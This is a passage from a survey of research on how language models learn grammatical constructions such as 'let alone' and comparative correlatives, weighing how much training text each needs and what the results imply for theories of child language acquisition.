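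They tried to correct for such preferences by dividing each word's probability by its probability in a text without the relevant information. They concluded that even with this correction, no model did clearly better than chance. That conclusion is truer of BERT than of the large RoBERTa, whose corrected scores ranged from 52% to 78%.

OPT, a family of left-to-right models from Meta, had to choose between "Terry will be faster than John" and "John will be faster than Terry". The larger versions were almost always right, but in every item the correct conclusion had the names in the same order as the fact before it. When the researchers changed the fact to "Terry is less strong than John", which reverses the correct order, the scores fell towards zero. The models had been copying the order of the names. The word "less" does add a step of reasoning, but a model that merely found this step hard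 would have fallen towards 50%, the score expected from guessing.

Weissweiler and colleagues doubted that the models had seen too few examples, since comparative correlatives are easy to find in web text. They suggested instead that the models may lack something people have, such as the chance to ask what a speaker meant or to watch the rule at work, or that the models' design may be unable to represent this kind of meaning. Later results show that a model can get further than this from text alone.

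### Look-alikes in large models

By 2024, large models could draw the right inference from most common constructions. In *Beyond Memorization*, Scivetti, Torgbi and colleagues (2025) gave models real sentences, each containing one of eight constructions, and asked whether a second sentence followed from the first or contradicted it. For example, "I brushed my hair smooth" implies that the brushing made the hair smooth. OpenAI's GPT-4o did about as well as people on 435 such items, and OpenAI's o1 did about as well as people on a subset of them. GPT-4o scored at least 88% on every construction and was weakest on the comparative correlative and "let alone".

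The researchers then chose a second set of 99 sentences with the same sequence of word types but a different meaning. "A famous emperor buried scholars alive" looks like the sentence about hair, but burying the scholars did not make them alive.

| | Common constructions (%) | Look-alikes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 90 | 83 |
| GPT-4o | 88 | 58 |
| o1 | 90 | 46 |
| Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) | 74 | 52 |
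| GPT-3.5 | 60 | 26 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | 59 | 38 |

The models used the same labels successfully on the common constructions, so the format of the question can't explain the whole drop in scores. Adding three examples to the prompt raised GPT-4o's score on the common constructions from 88% to 96% but left its score on the look-alikes at 57%. The models often seem to have applied the meaning of the more familiar construction to the look-alikes. For instance, GPT-4o judged that "I bought the apples fresh" contradicts the statement that the apples were fresh before the purchase.

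The human figures come from agreement among the researchers, who revised the first set of items until they agreed on 90% of them. Ordinary speakers might do worse, particularly on the look-alikes. The models are from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may not make the same mistakes.

The prompt also makes a difference. In *From Form to Function*, Bonial, Pellegrin and colleagues tested two models on 1,500 inference items of this kind. The best combination of model and prompt reached 94%, with worked examples of the task in the prompt.

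### Are the two kinds of test comparable?

To get a BLiMP item right, a model may only need to match "cats" with "annoy" rather than "annoys". To get a CxMP item right, it must interpret the construction, identify what "the one who provided" refers to and connect the two sentences, so it may fail for reasons other than the construction. Scivetti and colleagues raise this objection to their own finding that Pythia learned the form of "let alone" before its meaning.

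Suppose a model's knowledge of a construction grows steadily from 0 to 100, and it needs a level of 20 to answer a form item correctly and 70 to answer a meaning item. Its form score will rise long before its meaning score, even though it is learning only one thing. A gap between the two scores is therefore not enough to tell whether the model learns form and meaning separately.

Pythia's gains in form and in meaning don't correlate, which seems to be better evidence that the two are learned separately. But the form score peaked so early that there were few later gains in form to compare with the gains in meaning.

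The way a model is tested can also create a gap between form and meaning. In *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, He, Nie and colleagues (2024) tested the same 7 to 8 billion parameter models in three ways. They asked the model which of two sentences was better, compared the probabilities it gave them, and trained a classifier on its internal numbers. On sentence structure, the models scored 97% with the classifier and 56.1% when asked directly. Weissweiler and colleagues used a classifier for form and the model's own predictions for meaning, so some of the difference they found probably comes from the method.

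With each of the three methods, He and colleagues still found higher scores for form than for meaning, so the choice of method can't be the whole explanation. But their meaning test relied on facts about objects, such as whether a whisk or a cup adds air to a mixture. A model can lack such facts and still understand every construction in the sentence.

On some other tests, models learn meaning before form. Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2026), in *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?*, trained small left-to-right models on 10 million tokens of speech to children. After one pass through the text, the models preferred the sentence with the right verb almost 80% of the time, for example choosing "You can sit out here by me on the other stool" over the same sentence with "try" in place of "sit". They scored under 60% on subject-verb agreement in sentences like "The painter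 in front of the waiter enjoys". Models trained on adult conversation, books or Wikipedia also improved on verb choice before agreement.

This verb test is less demanding than CxMP. When Padovani and colleagues shuffled the words within every training sentence, the models' best score on it fell only from 93% to about 80%. Much of the test therefore measures which words tend to occur together, which a model can learn without learning how a sentence conveys its meaning. Some items in the agreement test, however, were hard because a noun such as "waiter" came between the subject and the verb.

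*Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* reports a second case in which form was harder than meaning. The larger models recognised coerced meanings, but even the largest failed to learn a restriction on form. English speakers say "the cat is asleep" but avoid "the asleep cat", and unlike the models, they extend this restriction to invented adjectives that begin with "a-". Bonial and colleagues attribute the difference to the evidence available in text, where words that clash with their context appear but phrases that speakers avoid do not.

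A fairer comparison would change only the construction. Researchers could ask a model who provided the receipt after "Gianna left Nancy with a receipt" and again after "Nancy got a receipt, and Gianna supplied it". If a human-scale model answers correctly only after the second sentence, the construction is the likely cause of its failure on the first. If it fails on both, its score near 50% on CxMP is weak evidence about whether it has learned what the construction means.

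## How much text does each kind of knowledge need?

Language models learn subject-verb agreement from about 10 million words. A model trained on 30 billion may still fail to learn that "Nobody ate more than two cookies" is fine and "Nobody ate at least two cookies" is odd. Most constructions fall between these extremes, and researchers estimate where by training the same kind of model on different amounts of text or by testing checkpoints from a single training run. Their estimates range from a few million words to many billions, depending on the construction, the test, the model and the training method. How often a construction occurs in the text is a fairly poor guide to how much text a model needs to learn it.

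### Sorting sentences by verb or by pattern

In 2000 Giulia Bencini and Adele Goldberg gave 17 people 16 sentences on cards and asked them to make four piles according to overall meaning. The sentences combined four verbs with four patterns, so people could sort by either. These invented sentences show the design for two of the verbs:

| Verb | One object | Two objects | Caused motion | Resultative |
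|---|---|---|---|---|
| throw | Maria threw a stone | Omar threw Lucy a towel | Peter threw his coat onto the bed | Nina threw the door open |
| slice | Ben sliced some cheese | Ana sliced David a pear | Ruth sliced the carrots into the soup | Karl sliced the envelope open |

On average, people sorted more by pattern than by verb. In a later study of Chinese speakers learning English, beginners sorted more by verb and advanced learners more by pattern.

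Li, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Neural reality of argument structure constructions*, adapted the experiment to RoBERTa and four smaller-scale versions of it, which learned from 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion tokens. They took four steps:

1. Generate 1,000 sets of 16 sentences like those above, using ten verbs.
2. Average a model's internal numbers over each sentence, taking them from the second-to-last layer.
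3. Have a clustering program divide each set of 16 averages into four groups.
4. Count how many sentences would have to change groups to give a perfect sort by verb, and how many to give a perfect sort by pattern.

Each count can range from 0 to 12. A model that sorted perfectly by verb would score 0 on the first count and 12 on the second, because each group would contain one sentence of each pattern and three of the four would have to move.

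Only the model trained on 1 million tokens sorted more by verb than by pattern. The preference for pattern appeared at 10 million tokens and grew with more text. Li and colleagues note the resemblance to how people learn English.

However, a model can prefer the pattern without sorting sentences well by it. For example, its groups could be seven moves from a perfect sort by pattern and nine from a perfect sort by verb. When the researchers plotted a set of sentences in two dimensions, the 1-million-token model showed no grouping by pattern, the 100-million-token model showed an unclear one, and only the 30-billion-token model showed a clear one. Two-dimensional plots leave out most of a model's internal numbers, so the 100-million-token model may separate the patterns better than its plot suggests. Even so, the pattern only starts to outweigh the verb at 10 million tokens, which is still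 far from separating the patterns cleanly.

Sentences that share a pattern also share some words. In the researchers' published example set, every caused-motion sentence contains "into" or "onto", and every two-object sentence contains two people's names. The clustering program could have used these words, so the result is better evidence about form than about meaning.

A second experiment tested meaning. The researchers filled patterns with random words, as in "She traded her the epicenter", and found that RoBERTa's internal representation of "traded" was closer to that of "gave" than to those of "made", "put" or "took". They tested only RoBERTa, so the experiment can't show how much text a model needs before it links the pattern to giving. They also warn that "gave" usually comes with two objects, so the similarity may again partly reflect form.

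The choice of layer may also have affected the sorting result. *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (Liu and Wu, 2026) studied 800 sentences from fiction, 200 each for the resultative, caused-motion, double-object and "way" constructions. BERT separated the constructions best in the fourth of its 12 layers. A classifier could identify the construction more than 90% of the time from the second layer onwards, compared with 25% by guessing. The smaller models might therefore have sorted better by pattern if Li and colleagues had used an earlier layer.

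The classifier had some easy clues, though. Every "way" sentence contains "way", and half of the double-object sentences came from a search that required a pronoun after the verb. Liu and Wu also tested one fully trained model, so their result shows only that 3 billion words are enough.

### Diminishing returns

In the first large study of text quantity and grammar, *Quantity doesn't buy quality syntax with neural language models*, van Schijndel, Mueller and Linzen (2019) trained 125 LSTMs, an older design than the transformer, on 2 million to 80 million words of Wikipedia. They then tested the models on agreement. When the verb came straight after its subject, models trained on 2 million words were right 95.6% of the time, and those trained on 10 million or more were right over 99% of the time. Accuracy improved less on harder sentences, levelling off at around 70% on ones like "The movies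 the security guard has are good", where "has" must agree with "guard" rather than "movies".

Averaged over all the sentence types, accuracy rose clearly between 2 million and 10 million words. It rose again between 20 and 40 million, but not between 10 and 20 million or between 40 and 80 million. The researchers then forecast how much text the models would need to reach human accuracy, assuming that every further doubling of the text would remove the same percentage of errors as the doubling from 20 to 40 million. On that assumption, each sentence type that the models had not yet mastered would need more than 10 billion tokens. The forecasts are this high because each doubling removes only a small share of the remaining errors. If a doubling removes 10% of the errors, halving them takes nearly seven doublings, or about 100 times as much text.

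The forecast applies to LSTMs. van Schijndel and colleagues argued that transformers had the same problem, since GPT and BERT did no better than the LSTMs on seven of ten sentence types despite learning from at least ten times as much text. But they scored the transformers differently from the LSTMs, and BERT could use only the words before the verb, which is not how it was trained. Later transformers trained on 100 million words have done much better on general grammar.

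Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020), in *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, drew learning curves for the same family of models that Li and colleagues later used. They applied several kinds of test to each model, and the tests gave very different answers:

| Knowledge tested | Words of text needed |
|---|---|
| Parts of speech and sentence structure, read from the model's internal numbers | About 10 million for 90% of the improvement |
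| Agreement (BLiMP) | Nearly all of the improvement between 1 and 10 million |
| Questions such as "What did she buy?" (BLiMP) | 90% of the improvement between 1 and 100 million |
| Quantifiers such as "at least" (BLiMP) | Not learned even at 30 billion |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to by common sense | Little improvement before 1 billion |
| Text comprehension, after further training on each task | Fastest improvement above 1 billion, still rising at 30 billion |

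With 100 million words, the models came within nine points of human accuracy on BLiMP as a whole, and 30 billion words added only six more points. "Improvement" means progress towards the best score that any model reached, so a curve can flatten while the models are still far from perfect. The researchers kept the best three of 25 training runs for each of the smaller amounts of text and the best three of ten for a billion words, which probably inflates the scores for the smaller amounts a little.

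Zhang and colleagues suggest two reasons why agreement comes early: it is very common, and the words that have to agree are usually close together. Questions with "what" or "who" are rarer, and the linked words are often further apart. Their data can't separate the two explanations.

Models trained on billions of words can also have gaps in grammar itself. Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026), in *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, trained a left-to-right model with 124 million parameters on 100 million tokens of web text and then on 10 billion. Its BLiMP score rose from 74.8% to 80.1%, but one of its worst patterns did not improve. The model should assign a higher probability to sentences like "It's himself that Robert attacked" than to ones like "It's himself that attacked Robert". It did so 37.2% of the time with the smaller text and 36.2% with the larger one.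 Llama 3, with 70 billion parameters and more than 15 trillion tokens of training text, scored 49.6% on this pattern, about what guessing would give.

### A shared mechanism for questions and statements

In "What did the student make?", linguists call "what" the filler and the empty place after "make" the gap. A rarer kind of sentence, called topicalization, also links a filler to a gap, but it puts the object first for emphasis, as in "This robot, the student made". Many linguists think that all such sentences depend on one mechanism. Earlier tests had shown that small models learn the link only in part. Desai and Nair looked inside a small model at 19 checkpoints, saved after 1 million to 100 million tokens, to see whether it handles the two kinds of sentence in the same way.

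They used a method called distributed alignment search. It starts with two unfinished sentences. After "Did the teacher like", the model expects an object such as "him". After "Who did the teacher like", it expects a question mark, because "who" is already the object. The method then works as follows:

1. Record the model's internal numbers at the same layer and word position in both sentences.
2. Learn a single direction in the space of those numbers that captures whether a filler is present.
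3. Change the numbers for the first sentence along that direction only, so that they match the second sentence there.
4. Let the model continue, and measure how far its prediction has moved from "him" towards the question mark.

In symbols, with *a* as the direction (scaled to length 1), step 3 is:

new state = state without "who" + *a* × [*a* · (state with "who" − state without "who")]

The score is the logarithm of the factor by which the odds change. If "him" was 10 times as probable as the question mark before the change, and the question mark is 30 times as probable as "him" afterwards, the odds have shifted by a factor of 300. That gives a score of 5.7, assuming natural logarithms. Based on results from other models, Desai and Nair treat scores of 3 to 6 as a sign of an emerging mechanism and scores above 8 as a strong one.

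To test whether the model used the same mechanism for both kinds of sentence, they learned the direction from one kind and applied it to the other. If the model handled the two separately, this should have had little effect.

| Direction learned from | Applied to | Score after 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Other questions | 10.6 |
| Topicalized sentences | Other topicalized sentences | 9.8 |
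| Topicalized sentences | Questions | 7.8 |
| Questions | Topicalized sentences | 6.2 |

So the model has a partly shared mechanism after 100 million tokens. Even the lowest score means that the odds changed about 500-fold. But the effect is weaker across the two kinds of sentence than within either, and it was also weaker when one sentence was about a person and the other about a thing. The model acquired the mechanism gradually. For questions alone, the score rose from about 0.8 after 1 million tokens to 3 after 10 million, and it passed 8 only after about 50 million.

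The researchers tried 12 layers and six word positions and reported the best combination, which raises the scores somewhat. But the same search found almost nothing after 1 million tokens, so it does not produce high scores by itself. More seriously, as Desai and Nair mention, the expected continuations are punctuation marks, so the direction may partly reflect whether a sentence can end at that point. They also did not test the restrictions on where a gap can occur.

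The model reached the 100-million-token checkpoint at the end of its first pass through its text. Over nine more passes, the mechanism kept getting stronger until somewhere between 500 and 700 million tokens, but transfer between the two kinds of sentence levelled off after the first pass. Rereading seems to have strengthened what the model had learned about each construction without making it much more general.

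Questions are far more common than topicalized sentences, so Desai and Nair expected the direction learned from questions to transfer better. Instead, the direction learned from topicalized sentences transferred slightly better, by 0.57 on average. The paper's appendix and one of its figure captions are inconsistent about whether this difference lasts through the later passes.

### Does frequency predict learning?

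If models learned constructions simply by seeing enough examples, they should learn the more common ones better. The next table compares how often each construction occurs in a human-scale training text with what models learned from that text.

| Construction | Examples in the text | What the score measures | Score | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datives ("She gave him a book") | 66,822 of each form | Correlation with human preferences between the forms | 0.50 | 0 |
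| "A beautiful five days" | 2,448 | Correct phrase beats four garbled ones | About 70% | 6% to 20% |
| "Let alone", form | Under 300 | Three tests of grammar | 88% to 99% | 25% |
| "Let alone", meaning | Under 300 | Which item is further along the scale | 4.9% | 25% |
| "Let alone", in GPT-BERT's text | 439 | Average probability of the hidden words | About 94% | Near 0 |
| "Much less", used like "let alone" | About 100 | Average probability of the hidden words | About 57% | Near 0 |

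The counts are approximate. Yao and colleagues balanced and filtered their datives after a broad search that flagged 2.57% of the utterances in the corpus, or about 240,000, including false hits such as "burning it to the ground". Rozner and colleagues estimated the figure for "much less" by counting the cases in which RoBERTa gave both words a probability of at least 90%. RoBERTa sometimes gives genuine examples lower probabilities, so the true number is probably a little higher. The two figures for "let alone" differ because they come from different texts.

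Only the last two rows use the same model and the same test. In them, GPT-BERT learned the more common construction, "let alone", better than "much less". This does not hold for the other small models. Four of the eight gave higher probabilities to "much less", but their averages were all below 8%, so none of the four had really learned either phrase. "Much" and "less" are common words, which may make them easier for a weak model to guess.

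In the rest of the table, scores do not rise steadily with frequency. Datives are more than 400 times as common as "let alone", yet the models matched human preferences on them only moderately well. GPT-2, trained on far more text, reached 0.59, so a lack of examples is unlikely to be the main limit. "A beautiful five days" is at least eight times as common as "let alone", but models did no better on its form. Converted to accuracy on single comparisons, its 70% is roughly 91%, and the scores for the form of "let alone" are roughly 94% to 99%. The "let alone" tests only compare the phrase with "and", so they may be easier.

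The two rows for the form and meaning of "let alone" show more clearly that frequency fails to predict scores. They come from the same models and the same few hundred examples, but the scores are at opposite ends of the scale. The number of examples cannot explain any of that gap, though model size may explain part of it.

Frequency also fails to predict what models learn when a construction is absent from their training text. After the researchers removed every example they could find, models in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* still chose "a beautiful five days" 47% of the time, and those in *Unpacking Let Alone* still scored 92% to 98% on form. They had learned much of the pattern from other sentences. Models cannot easily learn an arbitrary choice of words this way, such as "nuts" and "bolts" in the idiom. Rozner and colleagues suggest that a model probably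 has to see such fixed words together to learn them, so frequency should matter most for these phrases.

Even with the same amount of text, models differ widely in how well they learn a phrase. The four small models trained on 100 million words assigned the hidden words in "let alone" average probabilities ranging from about 2% to 94%. The version of GPT-BERT trained on 10 million words reached about 49%, higher than three of those four. If "let alone" was as common in its text as in the 100-million-word text, the model had seen the phrase only about 44 times.

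Renduchintala and Bhatia tested the effect of frequency directly by adding examples. They took the nine BLiMP patterns on which their model did worst and, for each one, replaced 1% of the training text with passages written by a larger language model. These contained about 3,000 sentences of the chosen pattern. The model's scores rose on eight of the nine. In some cases, very few examples were enough:

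| Pattern | No added examples | About 30 | About 300 | About 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It's himself that Robert attacked | 37.2 | 72.3 | 71.3 | 78.9 |
| Only the doctors she trusts have ever called | 20.9 | 41.9 | 31.0 | 69.4 |
| The actresses who thought about Alice hurt themselves | 49.0 | 46.1 | 49.6 | 46.0 |

Thirty examples, each shown to the model 20 times, almost doubled the first score and raised it well above Llama 3's. Three thousand examples did not improve the score on the third pattern, where the nearby "Alice" makes the wrong word, "herself", more likely. The researchers think the model may need many more examples of this pattern. The model may instead have had enough examples already and still matched the pronoun to the nearest noun.

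Some of the smaller gains are doubtful. Two of the eight improvements were only 12 and 13 points, and scores on patterns that the added passages did not target still rose by up to 7.5 points and fell by up to 11. The added sentences also followed the same templates as the test, so the model may have learned a sentence frame rather than a rule about reflexive pronouns. Still, the difference between the first and third rows is too large to be chance, so no fixed number of examples is enough for every construction.

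### Why there is no single threshold

How much text a model needs depends as much on the test as on the construction. Li and colleagues found that models began to group sentences by pattern after 10 million tokens, and they compared this to an earlier finding that models trained on more text rely less on superficial features. But the earlier study, *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020), found that change between 1 billion and 30 billion words, which is at least 100 times as much text. It tested whether models use grammatical or superficial features to learn a new task when either would work. A model can represent a grammatical distinction long before it relies on that distinction to learn a new task.

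Model size also matters. In van Schijndel and colleagues' LSTMs, increasing each layer from 100 to 400 units improved agreement, but going to 800 or 1,600 brought no further improvement. For the meaning of "let alone", the number of parameters seemed to matter more than the amount of text. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review that compared BLiMP scores from 25 papers, found that larger models and those trained on more text generally do better, and that masked models tend to score higher than left-to-right ones. Larger models usually get more text, so it is hard to separate the two effects by comparing published papers.

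The training method can also affect how much text a model seems to need. *A Systematic Assessment of Language Models with Linguistic Minimal Pairs in Chinese* (2024) tested 705 checkpoints of models trained on 3 billion tokens. On most patterns, accuracy barely improved over the first 100 million tokens and then rose sharply. This doesn't establish that 100 million tokens are too few, because a model at that point is only 3% of the way through its training, whereas a BabyLM model has finished. On several patterns, accuracy also dipped after about 100 million tokens before rising again, so a single checkpoint could have been misleading.

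Repeated passes over the same text can also reduce how much text a model needs for comprehension. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which models trained on about 500 million words did as well on comprehension tasks as models trained on 34 billion. All the models processed 34 billion tokens in total, so those given the smaller text saw it about 68 times. Zhang and colleagues' own models seemed to need billions of words, but part of what they needed may have been longer training.

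However much text a model reads, it will see some constructions only once or twice. *A Method for Learning Large-Scale Computational Construction Grammars from Semantically Annotated Corpora* (2026) describes a program that extracted a grammar from English text, and 48.4% of the grammar's constructions occurred only once. The constructions' frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which a construction's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. If the most common one occurs 100,000 times, the thousandth occurs about 100 times and the ten-thousandth about 10. A learner that needed 100 examples of each would learn 1,000 constructions from that text and 10,000 from a text ten times as long. Related patterns reduce the number of examples needed for some constructions, but many of the idioms that the small models failed on are probably among those a model sees only once or twice.

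## What do these results say about how children learn?

Experiments on small models suggest that 100 million words of text contain enough information for a learner without built-in grammar to learn the form of several rare constructions. Children could therefore, in principle, learn those forms from what they hear. The experiments don't show that children learn them the way models do. Small models still do much worse than five-year-olds on some of the patterns that generative linguists cite as evidence for an inborn grammar.

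### From a model to a child

The inference from a model to a child has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The model starts without any grammar.
2. It learns from no more evidence than a child gets.
3. It ends up knowing what a child knows about the construction.
4. So a child's input contains enough evidence for a learner without built-in grammar.

It is fairly safe to say that models start without grammar. Wilcox, Gauthier and colleagues point out in *Learning Syntactic Structures from String Input* that researchers have used the same kind of network to model photographs and the structure of proteins. A network can still have other biases. For example, a transformer can link any two words in a passage however far apart they are, and a different design might learn different things from the same text. *Some thoughts on Lan et al. 2024* (2025), a post from a reading group on language acquisition,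 asks whether large language models are neutral about language. This doubt hardly matters for rare constructions, since nobody suggests that transformers start with anything specific to "let alone".

The training data of human-scale models only roughly matches the evidence a child gets. GPT-BERT, for example, was trained for many passes on mostly written text and may have been exposed to "let alone" more often than children are.

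The claim that models end up knowing what a child knows is the weakest of the three. Models trained on a human-scale amount of text learned where "let alone" can go but not what it implies, so they learned only half of the construction. The evidence therefore supports the narrower conclusion that a child-sized amount of text is enough to learn the form of some rare constructions.

That conclusion still matters for usage-based theories, which include most versions of construction grammar. They hold that children learn language from what they hear, starting with first words and phrases and working up to abstract patterns. This can be true only if what children hear contains enough information to learn those patterns. Language models have now learned the form of "let alone" and "day upon day" from about as much text as a child hears, so for these patterns critics can no longer object that nobody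 has shown a general learner doing so.

A success of this kind can support claims of very different strength. Wilcox and colleagues discuss three ways to read one:

- as a counterargument to the claim that some piece of grammar must be inborn
- as an example of how grammar can emerge from general learning
- as a complete model of what speakers know

A counterargument requires the least evidence, because one learner that succeeds under fair conditions is enough. A complete model would have to match people in every respect, including their mistakes. They tested a version of GPT-2 trained on about 8 billion tokens, which they equate with about eight human lifetimes of language, so it could not serve even as a counterargument about children. Models trained on 100 million words come much closer to fair conditions.

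### Why this does not favour construction grammar

Generative linguists and construction grammarians agree that children learn irregular patterns from examples. So when a small model learns "let alone" or "the more, the merrier," it does something both sides expected a learner could do.

Models can learn some constructions, such as "a beautiful five days", from related patterns, but this doesn't show which theory of grammar is right either. A theory of grammar describes what a speaker ends up knowing, and many such descriptions are compatible with the probability a model gives to a phrase.

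The tests also fit poorly with construction grammar. Bunzeck and colleagues note that minimal pairs come from the generative idea that rules divide sentences into those that belong to a language and those that don't. Usage-based linguists see linguistic knowledge as a network of associations, in which acceptability is a matter of degree. A model could do well on minimal pairs without having anything like that network. To favour construction grammar specifically, evidence would have to show that a learner acquires a form together with its meaning, which human-scale models have failed to do.

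### Speech to children and other text

Most of the text in these experiments was not what adults say to children. Critics object that a model could succeed because it learned from written text that toddlers never hear, or fail because its training text lacked the simple, repetitive speech that adults use with them.

Researchers began training networks on transcripts of speech to children before the BabyLM Challenge. *Recurrent babbling* (2020) tested how much grammar a network acquires from limited input. In 2021 Philip Huebner and colleagues reported on BabyBERTa, a masked model trained on about 5 million words of speech to children. On Zorro, a grammar test they designed around words common in such speech, it did about as well as a RoBERTa model trained on 30 billion words. This suggested that the way adults talk to children might be unusually good training material.

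Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2025), in *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models*, tested this in three languages. They trained some models from scratch on transcripts of adults talking to children, and others on the same number of words from Wikipedia. Each set of text had 4.3 million words in English, 2.3 million in French and 3.8 million in German. The table shows the scores of their left-to-right models, each averaged over three training runs. Guessing would score 50%.

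| Test | Speech to children (%) | Wikipedia (%) |
|---|---|---|
| General grammar in English (BLiMP) | 61 | 61 |
| General grammar in English, words common in speech to children (Zorro) | 76 | 69 |
| Subject-verb agreement, English | 60 | 71 |
| Subject-verb agreement, French | 64 | 80 |
| Subject-verb agreement, German | 69 | 81 |

Speech to children won only on Zorro. Part of that advantage came from items about questions, which make up 40% of the English transcripts.

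The agreement test might have been unfair to the models trained on speech, because it contains nouns such as "surgeon" that adults rarely use with toddlers. Padovani and colleagues therefore wrote new pairs using only words that occur in both the transcripts and Wikipedia. Even on the pairs with words chosen to suit the transcripts, the Wikipedia models scored 8 to 10 points higher in all three languages.

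They suspect repetition is part of the reason. The same phrases recur constantly in speech to children, so a model can predict much of it from memory without working out a general rule. In line with this, word frequency tended to explain more of the weaker models' behaviour, but the correlation was modest (−0.34) and could easily be due to chance. The transcripts also contain agreement errors, which may have taught the models the wrong forms.

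These models were trained on only a fraction of the 10 million words in the smaller BabyLM corpus, so the results are about the earliest stage of learning. They also don't clearly conflict with what psychologists know about children. Padovani and colleagues cite a 2024 review that found little evidence that child-directed speech helps children learn, and that evidence was only in narrow areas such as intonation.

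### Changing the mix of sentence types

Speech to children differs from Wikipedia in vocabulary, topic and sentence length at once. Bunzeck and colleagues isolated one difference, the mix of sentence types. They collected 16.5 million words of German from transcripts, subtitles, books, children's encyclopedias and news, and used software to sort every sentence into one of eight types. From this they sampled three texts of 5 million words each, all from the same sources. One had the mix typical of speech to children, another the mix found in literature, and the third a mix halfway between.

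The researchers trained small models on each text in a single pass. One set processed the text letter by letter, and the other used standard tokens. The table gives results for the second set. The agreement figures are averages of the seven tests that the researchers report separately.

| | Like speech to children | Halfway | Like books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences without a verb (%) | 25 | 16.5 | 8 |
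| Questions (%) | 30 | 18 | 6 |
| Sentences with two or more main verbs (%) | 10 | 35.5 | 61 |
| Telling real words from invented ones (%) | 85 | 82 | 81 |
| Subject-verb agreement (%) | 71 | 75 | 82 |
| Knowing facts such as that shrimps have heads (%) | 51 | 52 | 52 |

Bunzeck and colleagues conclude that the mix matters little. This fits the letter-by-letter models, whose average agreement scores are 66%, 66% and 68%, but it understates the difference for the other models. For instance, when a relative clause came between subject and verb, the model trained on the book-like mix was right 98% of the time and the model trained on the child-like mix 78%.

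Their evidence about timing is more convincing. On each test, all three kinds of model began to improve after about the same amount of text and differed only in how steeply they improved. Bunzeck and colleagues infer that the amount of input matters more than its complexity. They also point out that the child-like mix has only about 820,000 sentences, as many as a child who hears 7,000 utterances a day would hear in about 120 days. So the models learned a fair amount of grammar from input full of fragments and questions, which generative linguists often describe as too poor to learn from.

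The child-like mix had questions and fragments in the same proportions as speech to children, but many of them came from novels and news.

For some patterns, the kind of text makes an enormous difference. English speakers can shorten "want to" in "Who do you want to kiss?" but not in "Who do you want to laugh?", because "Who do you wanna laugh?" is ungrammatical. Yang and colleagues trained transformers on 10 million words, about three-quarters of them transcribed speech. These models chose correctly 78% of the time, compared with 26% for models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia. Only about one Wikipedia sentence in 9,000 contains "wanna", so those models had almost nothing to learn from. On questions with a relative clause, such as "Will the man who did read the book leave?", the Wikipedia models were ahead, by 61% to 56%. (The paper's summary of its statistical analysis reports the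 opposite for questions, but its detailed scores favour Wikipedia at every size.)

The two results suggest that text helps if it contains the pattern or its close relatives, whoever the text was written for. This matters for constructions with fixed words, such as "let alone", which is probably rarer in speech to toddlers than in the books and web pages that trained GPT-BERT. Neither the German study nor the studies that compare speech with Wikipedia tested a construction of that kind.

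### Images, conversation and meaning

Children learn language among people and objects, while language models learn only from text. This difference weakens the evidence from models that fail to learn a construction much more than the evidence from models that succeed.

The image models in the BabyLM Challenge were disappointing, and adding conversation has not helped much either. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) reports that training on conversation did not make a small model communicate well. Neither did reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses, even when the method was inspired by child development. Padovani and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which models learned to connect recorded speech with its meaning. Speech to children helped at first, but models trained on speech to adults generalised better in the end.

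Some researchers have trained models on video from cameras that infants wore. Such models may help separate what children learn by looking from what they learn by listening. But sight cannot be essential to grammar, because, as Yang and colleagues point out, blind children learn language too. They still have touch, conversation and people who respond to them, so their success doesn't show that words alone are enough.

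Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023) add in *How poor is the stimulus?* that children may find it hard to learn from their surroundings. A child who hears "The dog wants to go out" has to work out which of the many things in view the speaker is talking about. Text also leaves out intonation, which may mark where phrases begin and end.

A quite different kind of learner gets the meaning along with the words. *A Method for Learning Large-Scale Computational Construction Grammars from Semantically Annotated Corpora* describes a program that reads sentences whose grammatical structure and meaning are already labelled. One of them is "Old Li Jingtang still tells visitors old war stories". The labels give the structure of the sentence and identify the speaker, the hearers and the thing told. The program then builds three linked constructions:

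1. One recognises "tell" used as a verb.
2. One links the pattern of a noun phrase, a verb and two more noun phrases to the roles of speaker, hearer and thing told. It doesn't mention "tell", so other verbs can use it.
3. One identifies the meaning as passing on information, which separates this use of "tell" from "I could not tell them apart".

After this one example, the program can interpret "Moses told the people every command in the law", a sentence it has never seen. If a later sentence contains "give" with two objects, the program links "give" to the same pattern. It goes through its text only once and ends up with tens of thousands of constructions. One of the two collections it learned from has 137,812 utterances, as many as a child hears in about 20 days at the rate Bunzeck and colleagues cite.

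This is the only learner in these experiments that acquires constructions in the full sense, as forms paired with meanings, and it needs very little text. But it starts with labels that no child gets. A child has to guess from the situation that somebody is telling somebody something, and find the phrases in the sentence unaided. The program shows that pairing forms with meanings is manageable once the learner has both, but it doesn't show how children get the meanings.

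### The poverty of the stimulus

The argument for inborn grammar allows that children learn from what they hear. As Yang and colleagues present it, the sentences a child has heard fit many possible rules, and a learner with only general abilities would have no obvious reason to choose the right one.

Researchers agree that children end up with the right rules, but they disagree about how poor the input is and how much a general learner could learn from it. The argument that the input is too poor concerns particular patterns, so a model's success on other patterns, including rare constructions, doesn't refute it, and the question has to be answered separately for each pattern.

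Wilcox, Futrell and Levy (2022), in *Using Computational Models to Test Syntactic Learnability*, tested whether language models learn where English allows gaps, such as the missing object after "make" in "What did the student make?". "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" is fine, but "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" is not, because its gap is in a place where English forbids one. Linguists call these places islands. The models expected a gap after a word like "what", and this expectation weakened inside islands. The researchers concluded that, for this structure, the results count against the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, which holds that what children hear is not enough to learn grammar without innate knowledge of language.

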